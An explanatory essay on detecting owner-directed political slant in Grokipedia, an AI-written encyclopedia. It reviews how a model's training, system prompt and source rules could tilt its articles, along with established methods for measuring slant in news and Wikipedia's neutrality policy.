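# Detecting whether an AI-written encyclopedia is steered toward its owner's views

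## AI-written encyclopedias and how an owner could steer them

An AI-written encyclopedia is one whose articles are written by a large language model, a program trained on very large amounts of text to produce more text. The best-known example is Grokipedia, which Elon Musk's company xAI opened to the public on 27 October 2025 as a rival to Wikipedia. xAI's model, Grok, writes and revises the entries. Gildersleve (2025) described it in *Grokipedia falls flat, but AI is already rewriting Wikipedia’s future* as one of the first attempts to build an encyclopedia on a language model.

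Volunteers write Wikipedia in the open, and no single person controls it. Grokipedia's owner has well-known political opinions, and his company chooses the model, its instructions and the procedure for changing an article. An owner in that position could tilt many articles without writing any of them, and readers would have trouble telling because they see only the finished text.

Slant is a systematic tilt of a text toward one political side, measured against a stated benchmark. The benchmark can be another text or a scale, and is often the Wikipedia article on the same subject. Owner-directed steering is slant that the owner, or staff acting for the owner, chose or caused. Because steering depends on how the text was produced, reading the articles is not enough to determine whether it occurred.

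Wikipedia's and Grokipedia's articles on George Floyd, whom a Minneapolis police officer murdered in 2020, illustrate the critics' concern. According to Semafor's *Elon Musk launches ‘anti-woke’ online encyclopedia powered by AI* (2025), Wikipedia's introduction focuses on the murder and the protests that followed, while Grokipedia's focuses on Floyd's criminal record and "riots causing billions in property damage". Every sentence in both introductions could be accurate, but the two differ in framing, which is the choice of words, emphasis and order that suggests how readers should judge a fact.

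### Size, versions and reach

At launch Grokipedia had 885,279 articles, about 12% of the number on English Wikipedia. Triedman and Mantzarlis (2025), in *What did Elon change?*, downloaded nearly all of them within three days. (Triedman is also a part-time contractor for Wikimedia Enterprise, which is affiliated with Wikipedia, but the two did this study independently of it.) Of the articles they collected, 56% carried a notice saying that the content came from Wikipedia, under a licence that allows reuse with credit. Grok appears to have written most of the others afresh. The notice is only a rough guide to an article's origin, since the entry on the Mejia Thermal Power Station in India lacks it but repeats Wikipedia's text word for word, including the slip "Commissioned on 1996".

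xAI labelled the launch release version 0.1. With version 0.2, on 21 November 2025, Grok began to carry out the reader suggestions that it approved. A mass rewrite seems to have swept the site on 14 March 2026, and some weeks later the updates stopped. DiResta and Robertson (2026), in *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn’t Tell Anyone*, compared archived copies of about 480 pages from before and after 24 April and found no change to the body of any of them. Updates resumed in September, and version 0.3 came out at the end of that month. IT之家's *马斯克的AI维基百科Grokipedia推出v0.3版本* (2026), a Chinese technology site's report on the release, gives the publisher as SpaceXAI, xAI's new name, and mentions a new logo and redesigned pages for the home screen and live edits. Anyone who studies Grokipedia therefore has to say which Grokipedia they sampled. A finding about the launch text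 may not hold for the text after the March rewrite.

The site had grown to over 6 million articles by August 2026, according to its landing page. Its readership is less certain. DiResta and Robertson cite an estimate from the web-traffic firm Similarweb that Grokipedia had 6.7 million visits in June 2026, which ranked it 11,022nd among the world's websites. They also found that Grokipedia's own counters show over 83 million views of the Barack Obama article since launch. That is hard to reconcile with Similarweb's figure for the whole site unless the counters include automated requests. Search traffic fell sharply again between August and September.

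Some people encounter Grokipedia's text without visiting the site, because chatbots and AI search tools cite it. Law (2026), in *Wikipedia vs Grokipedia*, used data from his employer Ahrefs, which sells search-marketing tools, and counted about 356,000 such citations by March 2026, most of them in ChatGPT and Google's AI Mode. Wikipedia had 24.9 million, about 70 times as many, but it had about 1,600 times as many estimated visits from search engines. Storyboard18's *Elon Musk’s Grokipedia begins surfacing in AI citations, raising accuracy concerns* reports an early 2026 estimate by the marketing firm Profound that Grokipedia received only 0.01 to 0.02% of ChatGPT's daily citations.

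### The path of an article, and where an owner could act

An article about a sitting US senator begins with someone's decision that the encyclopedia should cover her. A few days after Grokipedia's launch, Musk said his team had told Grok to take Wikipedia's top million articles and change their content. Triedman and Mantzarlis found that the Wikipedia versions of Grokipedia's launch subjects drew 69% of English Wikipedia's page views that October, which fits his account. Choosing subjects by readership leaves little room for politics. An owner could still drop a subject, but a missing title is one of the easiest things for an outsider to notice.

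The next step is choosing which articles to rewrite. Grok can keep the senator's entry close to Wikipedia's version or write a new one. In a random sample, Triedman and Mantzarlis found that the rewriting was concentrated on Wikipedia's best articles, especially biographies and articles on politics, society and history. They also suspect that xAI used different instructions for the adapted articles and the rewritten ones. An owner who wanted to steer the encyclopedia with little effort would do something similar, leaving the articles on football clubs and power stations alone and rewriting those on subjects people argue about. But the same pattern could arise innocently, for instance if xAI started with the subjects readers care about most.

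If Grok writes the article anew, the text depends on decisions xAI made earlier. The training data are the texts from which the model first learned. An owner could leave some out, repeat others, or add texts written to steer the model. This is slow and expensive, and it is imprecise because it affects everything the model does afterwards. Fine-tuning is further training that changes how the model behaves. In a common form, people or other models grade sample answers, and the training makes answers like the highly graded ones more likely. Whoever writes the grading guide can decide what counts as a good answer about immigration.

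The system prompt, the standing instructions a company gives its model before any task, is much easier to change. An employee can rewrite it in minutes without retraining the model, and the change affects every article written afterwards. One line telling the model to presume that press reports are biased would affect the articles about the senator, her opponents and everyone else, without naming any person or party.

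The model also has to find material to cite, so the company needs rules on which sites it may search and which it should prefer or avoid. Wikipedia publishes a similar guide, its perennial sources list, where volunteer editors record how reliable they judge often-debated sources to be. DiResta and Robertson call Grokipedia's approach to reputable sources "Musk-inflected". More than half of its launch articles acknowledged Wikipedia in a footer, but Triedman and Mantzarlis found only 445 citations to any site of the Wikimedia Foundation, Wikipedia's host, or about one in every 100,000. The model seems to have been instructed not to cite those sites. A source rule can tilt an encyclopedia politically while looking like ordinary quality control. In *Source Wars and Bespoke Realities*, DiResta sees this as much of the attraction of founding a rival encyclopedia, because the founder sets the rules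 and defines what counts as a fact.

Grok apparently also fact-checks its own articles, but a check by the same model under the same instructions is unlikely to catch a bias that those instructions introduced. 404 Media's *Grokipedia Is the Antithesis of Everything That Makes Wikipedia Good* criticized the launch version for giving readers no version history and no insight into how any article was made. This was slightly too sweeping, since the articles adapted from Wikipedia did carry a log of Grok's changes. Triedman and Mantzarlis found no such log for the articles Grok wrote itself, where steering would matter most.

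After publication, an owner's remaining way to steer an article is through the approval of corrections. A reader who spots a mistake in the senator's article cannot fix it, but can submit a suggestion for Grok to approve or reject. In the early months, the median decision took about three minutes. *Grok Is Now Editing Itself* (2026), a Columbia Journalism Review article, reports an analysis of these suggestions by the Tow Center, a journalism research group at Columbia University. By then Grok was making more than three quarters of the suggestions itself. It accepted about two thirds of its own and 70% of those from people. In one case, Grok proposed adding to the entry on the Democratic congresswoman Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez that she had refused an interview with a Fox News host, then rejected the proposal on the grounds that the episode was a minor personal conflict. That standard is defensible,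 but it would become a means of steering if Grok applied it to only one party's quarrels, which nobody could tell from a single decision.

The company can also switch the whole process off. By August 2026, DiResta and Robertson counted 13,002 unanswered suggestions. Political motives are a poor explanation for the freeze, because it kept out facts such as the stock-market flotation of SpaceX, Musk's own rocket company. Still, it showed how completely the site's contents depend on its operator. Wikipedia's edit history and the arguments between its editors are public, so a patient reader can usually find out who added a sentence and who objected. Grokipedia's log is the nearest equivalent, but its records can change. After the March rewrite, many suggestions that Grok had accepted began to appear as rejected, even where the article had kept the change.

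### Three claims that often travel together

The claim that Musk has slanted Grokipedia needs separate evidence that the text is slanted, that the slant favors his views, and that he caused it.

To show that the text is tilted, a researcher needs a large sample of articles picked by a rule fixed in advance, a stated benchmark, and a measure that could have given the opposite result. A collection of startling entries isn't enough, because determined critics would find some among 885,279 articles even if the encyclopedia were perfectly balanced. Such a collection does show that particular articles are bad, which may be reason enough to worry about them, but it is weak evidence about the rest.

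Showing that the tilt matches the owner's views requires a record of those views that is independent of the encyclopedia and preferably predates the articles. But millions of American conservatives share many of Musk's opinions, so an encyclopedia with an ordinary conservative slant would agree with him about immigration even if he had never given an instruction about it. The George Floyd introduction has the same weakness as evidence, because it fits many other people's views as well as Musk's. Subjects on which his views are unusual are more informative, such as his companies, his competitors, his personal quarrels and any issue on which he disagrees with the American right.

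Causation is the hardest to establish because it depends on what the article would have said if the owner had not intervened, which researchers cannot observe. They have to infer it from leaked or published instructions, testimony from staff, changes in the text that closely follow a change in the instructions, or experiments that give one model different instructions and compare the results. The company's structure is not enough to establish causation. In the CJR article, Ryan McGrady, who studies internet platforms at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, calls Grokipedia "unambiguously one person's encyclopedia project", and the same article says it is unclear how much Musk can affect Grok's decisions. Both can be true, because McGrady is describing who holds power over the project, which does not show that anyone used it.

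An owner could steer an encyclopedia by having twenty articles rewritten to suit his views, without noticeably changing the average slant of the whole site. A slant could also arise by accident, and the owner could learn of it, like it and decide to keep it. Although he did not create the slant, it is fair to call it steering from the moment he made that decision. Evidence of the decision would have to come from inside the company.

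### Other ways a tilt could arise

Several explanations compete with steering, and a good study tries to rule them out.

A model picks up unintended leanings from its training data. If the encyclopedia's leaning came from there, it should also show up when Grok answers questions outside the encyclopedia, and probably in other companies' models, since they learn from much the same public text. A leaning found only in Grok, or only in its encyclopedia articles, needs another explanation.

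The sources available to the model when it writes could also slant the articles. The Tow Center found that the edits Grok proposes seem to draw on trending topics and daily news on X, the social network that Musk owns. If the most active users of X lean right, their preoccupations would influence the articles even if nobody gave the model instructions about politics. It is hard to say whether this would count as steering, because someone at xAI presumably chose to connect the encyclopedia to X but may have done so because the feed was fast and free.

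One easily overlooked explanation for a flattering article is that the model has imitated the subject's supporters. Much of the web's material about a politician, party or firm comes from the subject's own site and from admirers, and a model that summarises this material can adopt its tone. This would produce flattering articles about right-wing figures, which look like slant when read on their own. If imitation is the cause, articles about left-wing figures should be equally flattering, so testing for it requires comparing the two groups.

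Error is another possible explanation for a lean. Tuquero (2025), in *Musk's AI-powered Grokipedia*, a review for the fact-checking organisation PolitiFact, found less care over sourcing and accuracy than on Wikipedia. Many such mistakes are not political. For example, Bill Adair, the journalist who founded PolitiFact, found that Grokipedia had two entries on him, one of which merged his career with that of a baseball coach of the same name. Errors of this sort should fall on all sides about equally, so a consistent lean suggests that error is not the whole explanation. But error can still produce a consistent lean if a model relies on poor sources that lean one way and repeats their mistakes.

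Outsiders may also try to steer the encyclopedia. DiResta and Robertson note that the edit logs contain attempts to bias entries politically, alongside spam and real corrections. Thirteen people had made 42.6% of human suggestions. Most of them may only want to fix dates and spellings, but a group that small could shift the tone of many articles if it wanted to and Grok accepted its suggestions.

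### The benchmark problem

All of this assumes a sound baseline to measure against, and Grokipedia's founders say there isn't one. The idea for the site came up in September 2025 in a public conversation between Musk and David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, who said that Wikipedia "is so biased, it's a constant war". Musk calls Wikipedia woke and, according to *Elon Musk’s ‘Grokipedia’ cites Wikipedia as a source* (Paoli, 2025), an "extension of mainstream media propaganda".

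The argument that Wikipedia leans left starts with its policy that articles should represent significant views in proportion to their prominence in reliable published sources. Volunteers decide which sources are reliable. If these volunteers and the newspapers they trust lean left, articles will lean left even when every editor follows every rule, and the lean will look like careful sourcing. Some critics add that when many people hold a view, an encyclopedia should describe it on its own terms before reporting that experts reject it. If the critics are right, a balanced article would be to the right of Wikipedia's, and a researcher who used Wikipedia as the benchmark would mistake the difference for bias in the balanced article.

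Some evidence supports them. *Who Gets to Edit the Internet?* (2025), an account of the dispute by the Australian radio station 7XS, cites a 2024 analysis by the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, which found that Wikipedia associates right-leaning political terms with more negative sentiment than left-leaning ones. Wikipedia co-founder Jimmy Wales disputes that it has a systematic bias. Even if Wikipedia's choice of sources is slanted, a different choice would not necessarily be fairer. Dezső, in *Elon Musk's latest move*, notes that Infowars, a conspiracy site, can easily serve as a reference on Grokipedia.

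Some differences from Wikipedia are not political. Adair (2026), in *Elon Musk's Grokipedia is littered with mistakes*, thinks Wikipedia could still learn from Grokipedia, which is good at finding details in obscure corners of the internet. Triedman and Mantzarlis cite the entries on the Canadian actress Ellen David, whose career Wikipedia covers in one very long sentence and Grokipedia in a readable summary with a table. A measure that counts every difference from Wikipedia as a possible sign of steering would count this summary against Grokipedia.

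Researchers can partly avoid the problem in three ways. They can check whether a cited source supports the sentence that cites it, which requires no view about Wikipedia. They can compare Grokipedia's treatment of Democrats with its treatment of Republicans, though even fair articles will differ because politicians have done different things. Or they can use several benchmarks with different leanings. If Grokipedia were well to the right of both Wikipedia and a respected centre-right source, it would be harder to call the difference a correction.

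This dispute affects the question of steering less than the question of slant. Musk built Grokipedia to change what Wikipedia says. If he is right about Wikipedia, some of the changes may be improvements, but he would still have caused them, and readers would still want to know which articles they affect.

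## How economists and political scientists measure slant in news

Researchers who study newspapers and television faced the benchmark problem long before Grokipedia existed, because nobody has a perfectly neutral newspaper to compare the others with. Several used the US Congress as a reference point. Its members speak in public almost daily, and their votes show where they stand, so a researcher can check which members use language similar to a newspaper's. Other researchers ask people, and more recently language models, to read the news and rate its slant.

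Slant is harder to measure in an encyclopedia than in news because an encyclopedia quotes few people, avoids slogans, and covers many subjects that Congress stopped discussing decades ago or never discussed.

### Counting the think tanks an outlet cites

In *A Measure of Media Bias* (2005), Groseclose and Milyo counted how often 20 American news outlets cited think tanks and policy groups, such as the Heritage Foundation and the NAACP. They also counted how often members of Congress cited the same groups in speeches between 1993 and 2002. Each member had a score based on ratings from Americans for Democratic Action (ADA), a liberal lobby group that grades members on selected votes. The average Republican scored 16 and the average Democrat 84. Each outlet received the score of an imaginary member of Congress who would cite the same groups in the same proportions.

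They wanted only cases in which a group served as a disinterested expert, so they dropped citations that criticised the group or gave it a political label, as in "even the conservative Heritage Foundation". They also left out editorials and letters.

Their model gives each group *j* two numbers. The first, aⱼ, is its general appeal, for instance because its research is good. The second, bⱼ, is how much its appeal grows as the speaker becomes more liberal. When a member with ADA score *x* cites some group, the probability that it is group *j* is

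P(j) = exp(aⱼ + bⱼx) / Σₖ exp(aₖ + bₖx)

The formula for a news outlet is the same, with an unknown score *c* in place of *x*. A computer then searches for the values of *a*, *b* and *c* that make the observed citations most likely.

In an invented example with only two groups, the conservative group has a = 0 and b = 0, because one group must serve as a fixed point, and the liberal group has a = −1.5 and b = 0.04. The ratio of liberal to conservative citations is then exp(−1.5 + 0.04c). If a newspaper cites the liberal group twice as often as the conservative group, −1.5 + 0.04c must equal the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.69, so c is about 55. Groseclose and Milyo put the average American voter at 50, which would make the newspaper slightly left of center.

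In the real data, 18 of the 20 outlets scored to the left of the average member of Congress. The exceptions were the *Washington Times* (35.4) and Fox News' *Special Report* (39.7). The *New York Times* scored 73.7, close to the Democratic senator Joe Lieberman. The strangest result was the score of 85.1 for the *Wall Street Journal*'s news pages, which put them to the left of the average Democrat. Groseclose and Milyo defended this result by noting that the paper keeps its newsroom separate from its conservative editorial page.

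They called what they measured "bias", but explained that it had nothing to do with accuracy or honesty and that "slant" would be an equally good word. The statistician Gelman (2007), who was fairly positive about the study, thought "bias" was the wrong word because it implies a distance from some truth, which the method does not measure.

The political scientist Brendan Nyhan (2005) raised a more serious objection, that reporters and politicians may choose whom to cite in different ways. The formula uses the same a for both. Suppose reporters find the liberal group in the invented example one and a half times as useful as politicians do, for a reason unrelated to politics, perhaps because it is easier to reach by phone. That adds about 0.4 to its a for reporters. The model has no separate term for this difference, so it counts the extra 0.4 as ideology and adds 0.4 / 0.04 = 10 points to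 the newspaper's score. The newspaper's true score would be 45, on the other side of the center.

The result also depends heavily on a few groups. VoxEU, a website where economists summarise research, reports that John Gasper found the liberal bias essentially disappears without the National Taxpayers Union, an anti-tax group. Members of Congress cited that group 566 times, more than any other, but the outlets cited it only 63 times. Even one politician can distort a group's score. The American Civil Liberties Union scored almost exactly at the center, largely because Senator Mitch McConnell kept citing its opposition to a campaign finance bill he disliked. Without his citations, its score rises from 49.8 to 55.9.

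Encyclopedias seldom present think tanks as experts the way reporters do, but they have long reference lists. A researcher could instead count the websites they cite, after finding some way to place those sites from left to right. Nyhan's objection would then be stronger, because an encyclopedia may cite a partisan site merely for a date of birth, and the count would treat that citation like one for a disputed claim. The score would also still be sensitive to single sources. If xAI told Grok to avoid one large newspaper, the score could shift a good deal while the sentences hardly changed. That shift would help a researcher discover a rule about sources, but it would be misleading as a measure of the text.

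### Finding the phrases that separate the parties

*What Drives Media Slant* (Gentzkow and Shapiro, 2010) replaces the list of think tanks with the phrases that best distinguish Republican from Democratic speech. *Thoughts on Groseclose book on media bias* (Gelman, 2011) describes this as generalizing the citation method.

They began by counting every two- and three-word phrase that each party used in Congress in 2005, after removing very common words and word endings. They then dropped phrases that were very rare or very common in newspapers, which removed procedural talk such as "yield the remainder of my time". They ranked the remaining phrases by a chi-square statistic:

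χ² = (R·D′ − D·R′)² / [(R + D)(R + R′)(D + D′)(R′ + D′)]

Here R and D are the numbers of times Republicans and Democrats used the phrase, and R′ and D′ are the numbers of times they used all other phrases of the same length. The statistic is large when the parties use a phrase at different rates and use it often enough to make chance an unlikely explanation. A simple ratio of R to D would favor phrases that one Republican said once and no Democrat said. Gentzkow and Shapiro kept the top 500 phrases of each length. One was "death tax", which opponents of the tax on inherited wealth coined to suggest that it applied to everyone. Republicans said "death tax" 365 times and "estate tax" 46 times, while Democrats said "death tax" 35 times and "estate tax" 195 times.

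The next step links the phrases to ideology. As their measure of a member's ideology, *y*, Gentzkow and Shapiro used George W. Bush's share of the two-party vote in the member's district or state in 2004. For each phrase they fitted a straight line, f = a + by, where f is the phrase's share of all the selected phrases that the member used. A positive b means that members from more Republican places use the phrase more. They then looked for the value of y that best fits a newspaper's own shares:

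ŷ = Σ b(f − a) / Σ b²

Both sums run over all the phrases. The table gives an invented example with three phrases and two members of Congress, a Democrat from a district where Bush won 30% of the vote and a Republican from one where he won 70%. Each member used the three phrases a total of 100 times, as did the newspaper.

| Phrase | Democrat (y = 0.3) | Republican (y = 0.7) | a | b | Newspaper |
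|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| death tax | 10 | 50 | −0.2 | 1 | 20 |
| estate tax | 50 | 10 | 0.8 | −1 | 40 |
| tax rate | 40 | 40 | 0.4 | 0 | 40 |

For "death tax", the share rises from 0.1 to 0.5 as y rises by 0.4, so b is 1. "Tax rate" has no effect on the score because both members use it equally. The newspaper's score is

ŷ = [1 × (0.2 + 0.2) − 1 × (0.4 − 0.8)] / (1 + 1) = 0.4

The newspaper talks about taxes like a member from a district where Bush won 40% of the vote.

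Gentzkow and Shapiro scored 433 daily newspapers this way and found that readers' politics explained far more of the differences among papers than the owner's identity did. Their index compares newspapers with one another and has no zero point for unbiased reporting. When they applied it to members of Congress, the scores had a correlation of 0.61 with the members' actual ideology. From this they estimated that 63% of the variation among newspapers was probably noise. The index's correlation with readers' own ratings of newspapers was 0.40.

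This noise matters less for a newspaper, which used the phrases more than 13,000 times a year on average, than for an encyclopedia article, which may use two or three of them. With the invented numbers above, an article that says "death tax" once and uses neither of the other phrases scores 1.0, as if it came from a district where everyone voted for Bush, while one that says "estate tax" once instead scores 0. The index might work for a whole encyclopedia, or for all its articles on American politics, but it is close to useless for a single article, so it could easily miss an owner who steered only twenty articles.

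Phrase counts can also reflect an article's subject rather than its slant. The most Democratic phrases of 2005 included "Rosa Parks", and the most Republican included "Saddam Hussein" and "Grand Ole Opry". A biography of Rosa Parks would therefore score as Democratic whatever it said about her. The *Chicago Defender* often used the phrase "African American", which was much of the reason its score was more than 13 standard deviations from the mean. Gentzkow and Shapiro had to exclude the newspaper because of that score.

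In an encyclopedia this happens all the time, because an article's subject determines much of its vocabulary. An article about the estate tax has to use the tax's legal name. If it used "estate tax" 60 times, "death tax" twice and "tax rate" 38 times, it would score 0.21 in the invented example, well to the left of the Democrat's 0.3. Comparing two encyclopedias' articles on the same subject removes much of the problem, since both have to use the same names. Shane Greenstein and Feng Zhu have applied the phrase index to Wikipedia.

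### Partisan differences that are only chance

Two texts can also differ in thousands of phrases without differing in politics. *Measuring Group Differences in High-Dimensional Choices* (Gentzkow, Shapiro and Taddy, 2019) showed how serious this problem is. The study used a vocabulary of more than 500,000 phrases from congressional speech between 1873 and 2016 to estimate how easily a listener could guess a speaker's party from a single phrase.

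Let rⱼ be the probability that a Republican's next phrase is phrase *j*, and dⱼ the same probability for a Democrat. A listener who starts with no idea of the speaker's party, and who knows these probabilities, should believe after hearing phrase *j* that the speaker is a Republican with probability

ρⱼ = rⱼ / (rⱼ + dⱼ)

Partisanship is the probability that the listener will on average assign to the speaker's true party:

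π = ½ Σ rⱼρⱼ + ½ Σ dⱼ(1 − ρⱼ)

It equals ½ if the parties speak identically and 1 if they have no phrases in common.

Calculating π directly from the phrase frequencies in the transcripts gives badly wrong results when most phrases are rare. For example, if a Republican and a Democrat each say ten phrases picked at random from the same 10,000, the true value of π is ½. But there is about a 99% chance that their lists do not overlap, in which case every phrase appears to belong to one party and the calculation gives π = 1.

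Gentzkow and colleagues tested the simple calculation on the real data after assigning parties to speakers at random, which made the true value ½. The calculation gave a figure far above ½, and even dropping 99% of the phrases did not solve the problem. The size of the error also changed with the amount of speech in each session of Congress, which made past language wrongly appear just as partisan as language is now.

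They corrected the error in two ways. The leave-out method estimates ρ from everyone except the speaker whose phrases are being scored, so that her own accidental choices cannot count as evidence about her party. Their preferred method estimates a party effect for every phrase but adds a penalty proportional to the size of the effect. The estimated effect for a rare phrase is then zero unless the data strongly support a larger one. It also adjusts for speakers' state, region and sex, among other characteristics.

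With the preferred method, a listener to a one-minute speech would on average have assigned a probability of 54% to the speaker's true party in 1873–75, 57% in 1989–90 and 73% in 2007–09. Most of the rise came from the parties using different words for the same topic. *Gaining Insights on U.S. Senate Speeches* (Hofmarcher, Adhikari and Grün, 2022) found a similar rise from the early 1990s with a model that is not given the senators' parties. The model assumes that each senator's position on a hidden scale affects how often they use particular words when discussing a topic. The resulting gap between the parties had a correlation of 0.77 with the gap in DW-NOMINATE, a left-right score that political scientists compute from votes.

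The correction matters a great deal for long encyclopedia articles. An article of 10,000 words contains nearly 10,000 two-word phrases, and many of them occur only once. Two fair-minded writers covering the same subject would still choose many different phrases. A researcher who lists every phrase that appears in Grokipedia's version but not in Wikipedia's will therefore get a very long list, including some phrases that look political. If she tests 20,000 phrases and accepts a 5% risk of a false positive on each, about 1,000 will appear to distinguish the encyclopedias even if there is no real difference. The error also depends on the amount of text, so a new version of Grokipedia could seem more partisan than the old one only because its articles are shorter.

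The random-assignment check is easy to adapt. For each subject, the researcher flips a coin to decide which of the two articles to label as Grokipedia's, then calculates the gap between the encyclopedias, and repeats the whole process many times. The real gap should be larger than nearly all the random ones. When using the leave-out method, the researcher should exclude whole articles, because an article repeats its own names and terms.

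This check guards against chance differences, but not against differences in style. If Grok uses certain expressions unusually often, a computer could tell its articles from Wikipedia's almost perfectly without finding any political difference. It is therefore safer to learn partisan phrases from politicians first and then look for them in the encyclopedias. The model of Hofmarcher and colleagues would be risky here, because the main difference it found might be between how a machine writes and how volunteers write.

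Phrases learned from politicians also go out of date. In the Congress of 1987–88, "minimum wage" was one of the ten most Republican phrases, and by 2005 it was among the most Democratic. Researchers can avoid this problem with newspapers by comparing them with the Congress of the same year. But an encyclopedia article may cover a century of labor law, so no single year's phrases suit all of it.

### Asking people to rate articles

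Budak, Goel and Rao (2016), in *Fair and Balanced*, argue that most news articles neither cite policy groups nor use highly partisan phrases, and that those that do may not be typical, so they had people read the articles instead. They used software to pick out the articles about politics, which made up 14% of the 803,146 that 15 American news sites published in 2013. They then recruited 749 people online to rate 10,502 of these political articles. The researchers selected widely read articles more often.

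Each rater used a five-point scale to judge how positive or negative the article was toward Democrats and, separately, toward Republicans. Each answer corresponded to a number from −1 (most favorable to the left) to 1 (most favorable to the right), and the article's score was the average of the two. An article that was somewhat negative toward Democrats (0.5) and neutral toward Republicans (0) would score 0.25. Two people rated each article, and only one of them saw which outlet had published it. The main results use the other person's ratings.

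The outlets ranked much as expected, but the differences were small. The *New York Times* averaged −0.05 and Fox News 0.11. The largest difference was between two political blogs, Daily Kos at −0.24 and Breitbart at 0.17. Most news reports were neutral, and nearly all outlets were on average critical of both parties. Left-leaning outlets criticized Republicans more than centrist outlets did but did not praise Democrats more, and the reverse was true of right-leaning outlets.

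These findings do not necessarily contradict the "strong liberal bias" that Groseclose and Milyo reported, because the two studies measured different things. A report can rely on liberal experts without making either party look good or bad. Budak and colleagues acknowledge that an article may support a liberal or conservative position without favoring a party. The studies disagree more sharply about the *Wall Street Journal*, which Budak and colleagues' raters found relatively conservative, but they are eleven years apart and the newspaper changed owners in between.

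The two questions would suit encyclopedia articles about politicians and elections quite well, but they would be of little use for an article on climate science or the history of immigration, where slant would probably appear as support for a position. Reading time would also be a problem. The median rater spent a little over two minutes on a news article, while a long encyclopedia entry could take half an hour. A researcher could show raters only part of the entry, but would then need a fixed rule for choosing that part.

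A low rating alone would also not show slant. News about a Democratic scandal makes Democrats look bad in every outlet, and an accurate biography of a corrupt senator will make the senator look bad in any encyclopedia. The researcher should instead measure the difference in ratings between two articles on the same person, and look at the largest of these differences as well as the average.

### Using language models as raters

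Human raters are slow and expensive, so recent studies use an LLM judge, a large language model asked to rate a text. *The Media Bias Detector* (Haider, Tohidi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that visits the home pages of 21 news publishers five times a day. The published data cover more than 140,000 articles from ten of these publishers in 2024. OpenAI's GPT-4o rated each article without being told its publisher. It first wrote a short analysis, then gave one score from −5 to 5 for political lean and another for positive or negative tone. An article counts as leaning Republican, for example, if it matches the views, policies or concerns of Republicans, even if it doesn't mention the party. This definition covers some of the slant that the questions in *Fair and Balanced* would miss.

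The ratings were very stable: when Haider and colleagues ran the same instructions five times on 50 articles, the average correlation between runs was 0.99 for lean and 0.97 for tone. Three people also labeled samples of the data, and the model agreed with them about as well as they agreed with one another. This is good evidence that the model can rate lean and tone. But a model with a constant bias would be just as stable, and Haider and colleagues say they cannot rule out that both the model and the human raters are biased. They also decline to give any article or publisher a "bias score", since this would require an unbiased article for comparison.

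An article's subject can also skew a language model's rating of its slant. GPT-4o tends to rate articles that support social justice movements as leaning Democratic, even if they mention neither party. It might rate an encyclopedia's article on the civil rights movement the same way because of its subject. As with phrases and human ratings, comparing articles on the same subject helps reduce this problem.

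The researchers do not ask the model to rate the political lean of single sentences, because those ratings seemed unreliable. The same problem could affect attempts to highlight slanted sentences in a Grokipedia article. The researchers also rate headlines separately, and found that they often lean more Republican than the articles below them. This technique would transfer well to encyclopedias. Their articles have no headlines, but many readers stop after the introduction, so a researcher could compare the introduction's score with that of the rest.

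### Measuring what the text leaves out

Groseclose and Milyo thought that journalists rarely made dishonest statements and that most slant came from omission. Their example was a 2002 *New York Times* report that the tax authorities were auditing more of the working poor and fewer people with high incomes. Every statement in it was probably true, but none of the centrist and right-leaning outlets they checked mentioned these facts. They also explained that nobody can measure omission directly, because a researcher would need a list of all the facts and experts relevant to a story, and such a list has no natural end.

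One solution is to measure coverage of broad topics. Budak and colleagues had their raters sort articles by topic and then fitted this equation for each topic:

log[C / (1 − C)] = β₀ + β₁I + ε

C is the topic's share of an outlet's political articles, I is the outlet's overall slant, and ε is what the equation leaves unexplained. A positive β₁ means that outlets further to the right give the topic more attention. β₁ differed clearly from zero only for political scandals. Democratic scandals made up about 4% of political articles in the *New York Times* and almost 10% on Fox News, while Republican scandals made up 4% in the *Times* and 1.5% on Fox.

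The equation requires data from many outlets, and there are few encyclopedias. Their choice of subjects is also weaker evidence of slant than a newspaper's, because an encyclopedia has room for nearly everything. A researcher could still apply C within articles, for instance by measuring the share of each politician's biography that deals with scandals and comparing Democrats with Republicans.

Haider and colleagues look for facts that news outlets leave out. Their software groups articles about the same event, then groups sentences that state the same fact. The largest groups contain the facts that most publishers considered important, so a researcher can see which publishers omitted them. They also record whom each article quotes, which measures whose views an outlet passes on. Encyclopedias have fewer quotations, but a researcher could count phrases such as "critics argue" and note which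 side the critics are on. Grouping facts suits encyclopedias better, since two articles on the same person should share many facts. But with only two encyclopedias, there is no majority to show which facts matter, and a fact may be missing only because the article is shorter.

Comparing omissions by party helps distinguish slant from the effect of shorter articles. In a hypothetical example, Grokipedia omits 10% of the scandals in Wikipedia's biographies of Democrats and 30% of those in its biographies of Republicans. Shorter articles would not explain this difference unless Grokipedia had shortened the Republicans' biographies more. A defender of Grokipedia could still argue that Wikipedia had filled its biographies of Republicans with trivial scandals and that Grok was right to remove them.

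To answer that, a researcher needs a list that neither encyclopedia drew up. In a study that Groseclose and Milyo describe, the economists John Lott and Kevin Hassett similarly compared newspaper headlines about the economy with the official figures behind them. They found that nine of ten major newspapers were more likely to print a negative headline under a Republican president, even when the figures were equally good. For biographies of politicians, a researcher could use criminal convictions and formal reprimands by Congress instead of economic figures.

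## How Wikipedia enforces neutrality, and how neutral its articles are

Most researchers who study Grokipedia compare it with Wikipedia, so they need to know which way Wikipedia leans and how its articles are written. Volunteers write the articles and make nearly all the rules. The non-profit Wikimedia Foundation raises money and maintains the software but rarely changes the content. In theory, nobody can order the volunteers to change an article's political slant, though they can still introduce bias themselves.

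### The rules about content

Wikipedia's neutral point of view policy (NPOV) requires articles to represent the significant views that reliable sources have published, "fairly, proportionately, and, as far as possible, without editorial bias". Articles can still reach conclusions. Editors should state uncontested facts plainly, and attribute opinions and seriously contested claims to the people who hold them. For example, an article may state that a senator voted against a bill, but not that she is a disgrace to her party, though it can report that a named columnist thinks so.

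Due weight is the part of the policy that governs how much space each view receives. Editors decide this by a view's prominence in reliable sources, not its popularity with the public. In 2003 Wikipedia's co-founder Jimmy Wales offered a rule of thumb that editors still use. A majority view should be easy to support from standard reference works, and an editor should be able to name prominent supporters of a significant minority view. The view of an extremely small minority does not belong in a general article, whether or not it is true. Weight also depends on detail, placement and pictures, so an editor can violate the policy by giving an accurate sentence too much prominence.

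Suppose 40% of a country's adults believe that a vaccine is dangerous, while nearly all medical journals report that it is safe. Wikipedia's article should state that the vaccine is safe and describe the doubts as a belief that many people hold. A Wikipedia editor would consider this correct, but it would seem slanted to someone who thinks an encyclopedia should reflect the range of public opinion. Much of the dispute over Wikipedia's politics is about which of them is right, which can't be settled by measurement.

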